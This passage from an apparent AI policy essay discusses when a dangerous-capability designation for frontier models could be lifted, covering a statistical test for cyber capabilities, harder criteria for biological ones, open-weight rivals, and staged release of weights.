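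The third premise depends on which controls follow from designation. Inspection, better protection for weights and checks on customers could pass the test in the worked example even if many flagged models were harmless. A ban on possession, like those on chemical and biological weapons, would need much better evidence. A capable open-weight model from abroad would reduce the benefit of both the ban and the lighter controls.

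### Leaving the class

A capability's danger depends partly on other people's defences, which can improve. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give those defending computers an advantage. If defenders use it to repair old software, an ability that deserves strict control this year might be much less dangerous in three years. A designation that could not be lifted would then remain a burden after the reason for it had gone.

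Existing rules show how a classification can be ended. Officials review the American list of dangerous microbes at least every two years and have removed agents from it. Under the FRONTIER Act, each emergency order must state the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must rescind the order once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a developer's application within 14 days. The fentanyl order, by contrast, set no condition for ending the designation.

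For a cyber capability, an agency could state the condition as a test result. If it designates the ability to take over a well-defended network without human help, it could promise to lift the designation once the same model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts against networks with up-to-date defences. Twelve failures in a row wouldn't be enough, because a model with a true success rate of 22% would fail twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The agency would need about 300 straight failures. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, although failed runs might take longer and cost more.

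That test would have to include networks like those of small hospitals and water companies, which are slow to install security updates, as well as those of banks. A stronger model would also need its own test, since defences that stop one model may not stop its successor.

A rule for removing a biological capability from the class would be harder to write. Testers can't release a pathogen to find out whether a city's defences work, and a new vaccine may protect against one disease without reducing the danger from others. An agency could instead require several defences at once, such as reliable screening of DNA orders, rapid detection of outbreaks and enough protective equipment for essential workers. Experts would still have to judge whether these were sufficient.

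If a free open-weight model gives the same help as a closed one, controlling the closed one achieves little, which might also seem a reason to remove the capability from the class. The FRONTIER Act is unclear on this point. Its definition covers only help with weapons "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that its model is no longer covered once a rival publishes an equal one. But the exclusion for public information applies only when the source is something other than a foundation model, which suggests the opposite. Congress should settle this before it passes the bill. There is more reason to pay for defences once a dangerous ability is freely available, even though there may be less reason to restrict any one model.

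The British committee separately lists a need for stronger safeguards on irreversible release. Since nobody can take back published weights, an agency could lift controls on hosted use first and allow publication only after defences had held for a year or two.
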